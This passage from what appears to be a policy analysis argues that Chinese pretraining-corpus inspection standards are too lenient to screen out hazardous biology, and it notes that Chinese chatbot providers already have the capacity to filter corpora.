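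Even if the list included dangerous biology, a 96% pass rate would be far too lenient to control it. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier removed less than 1% of their web corpus, so the corpus could have passed the Chinese inspection with all of its dangerous biology still in it.

These standards are formally recommendations, but they matter because companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. A company that only publishes weights for download doesn't offer one, but DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai also run public chatbots in China, so they should already have the staff and software to screen a corpus. To filter for hazardous biology, they would mainly need a good definition of it, a much stricter threshold and a reason to do it.
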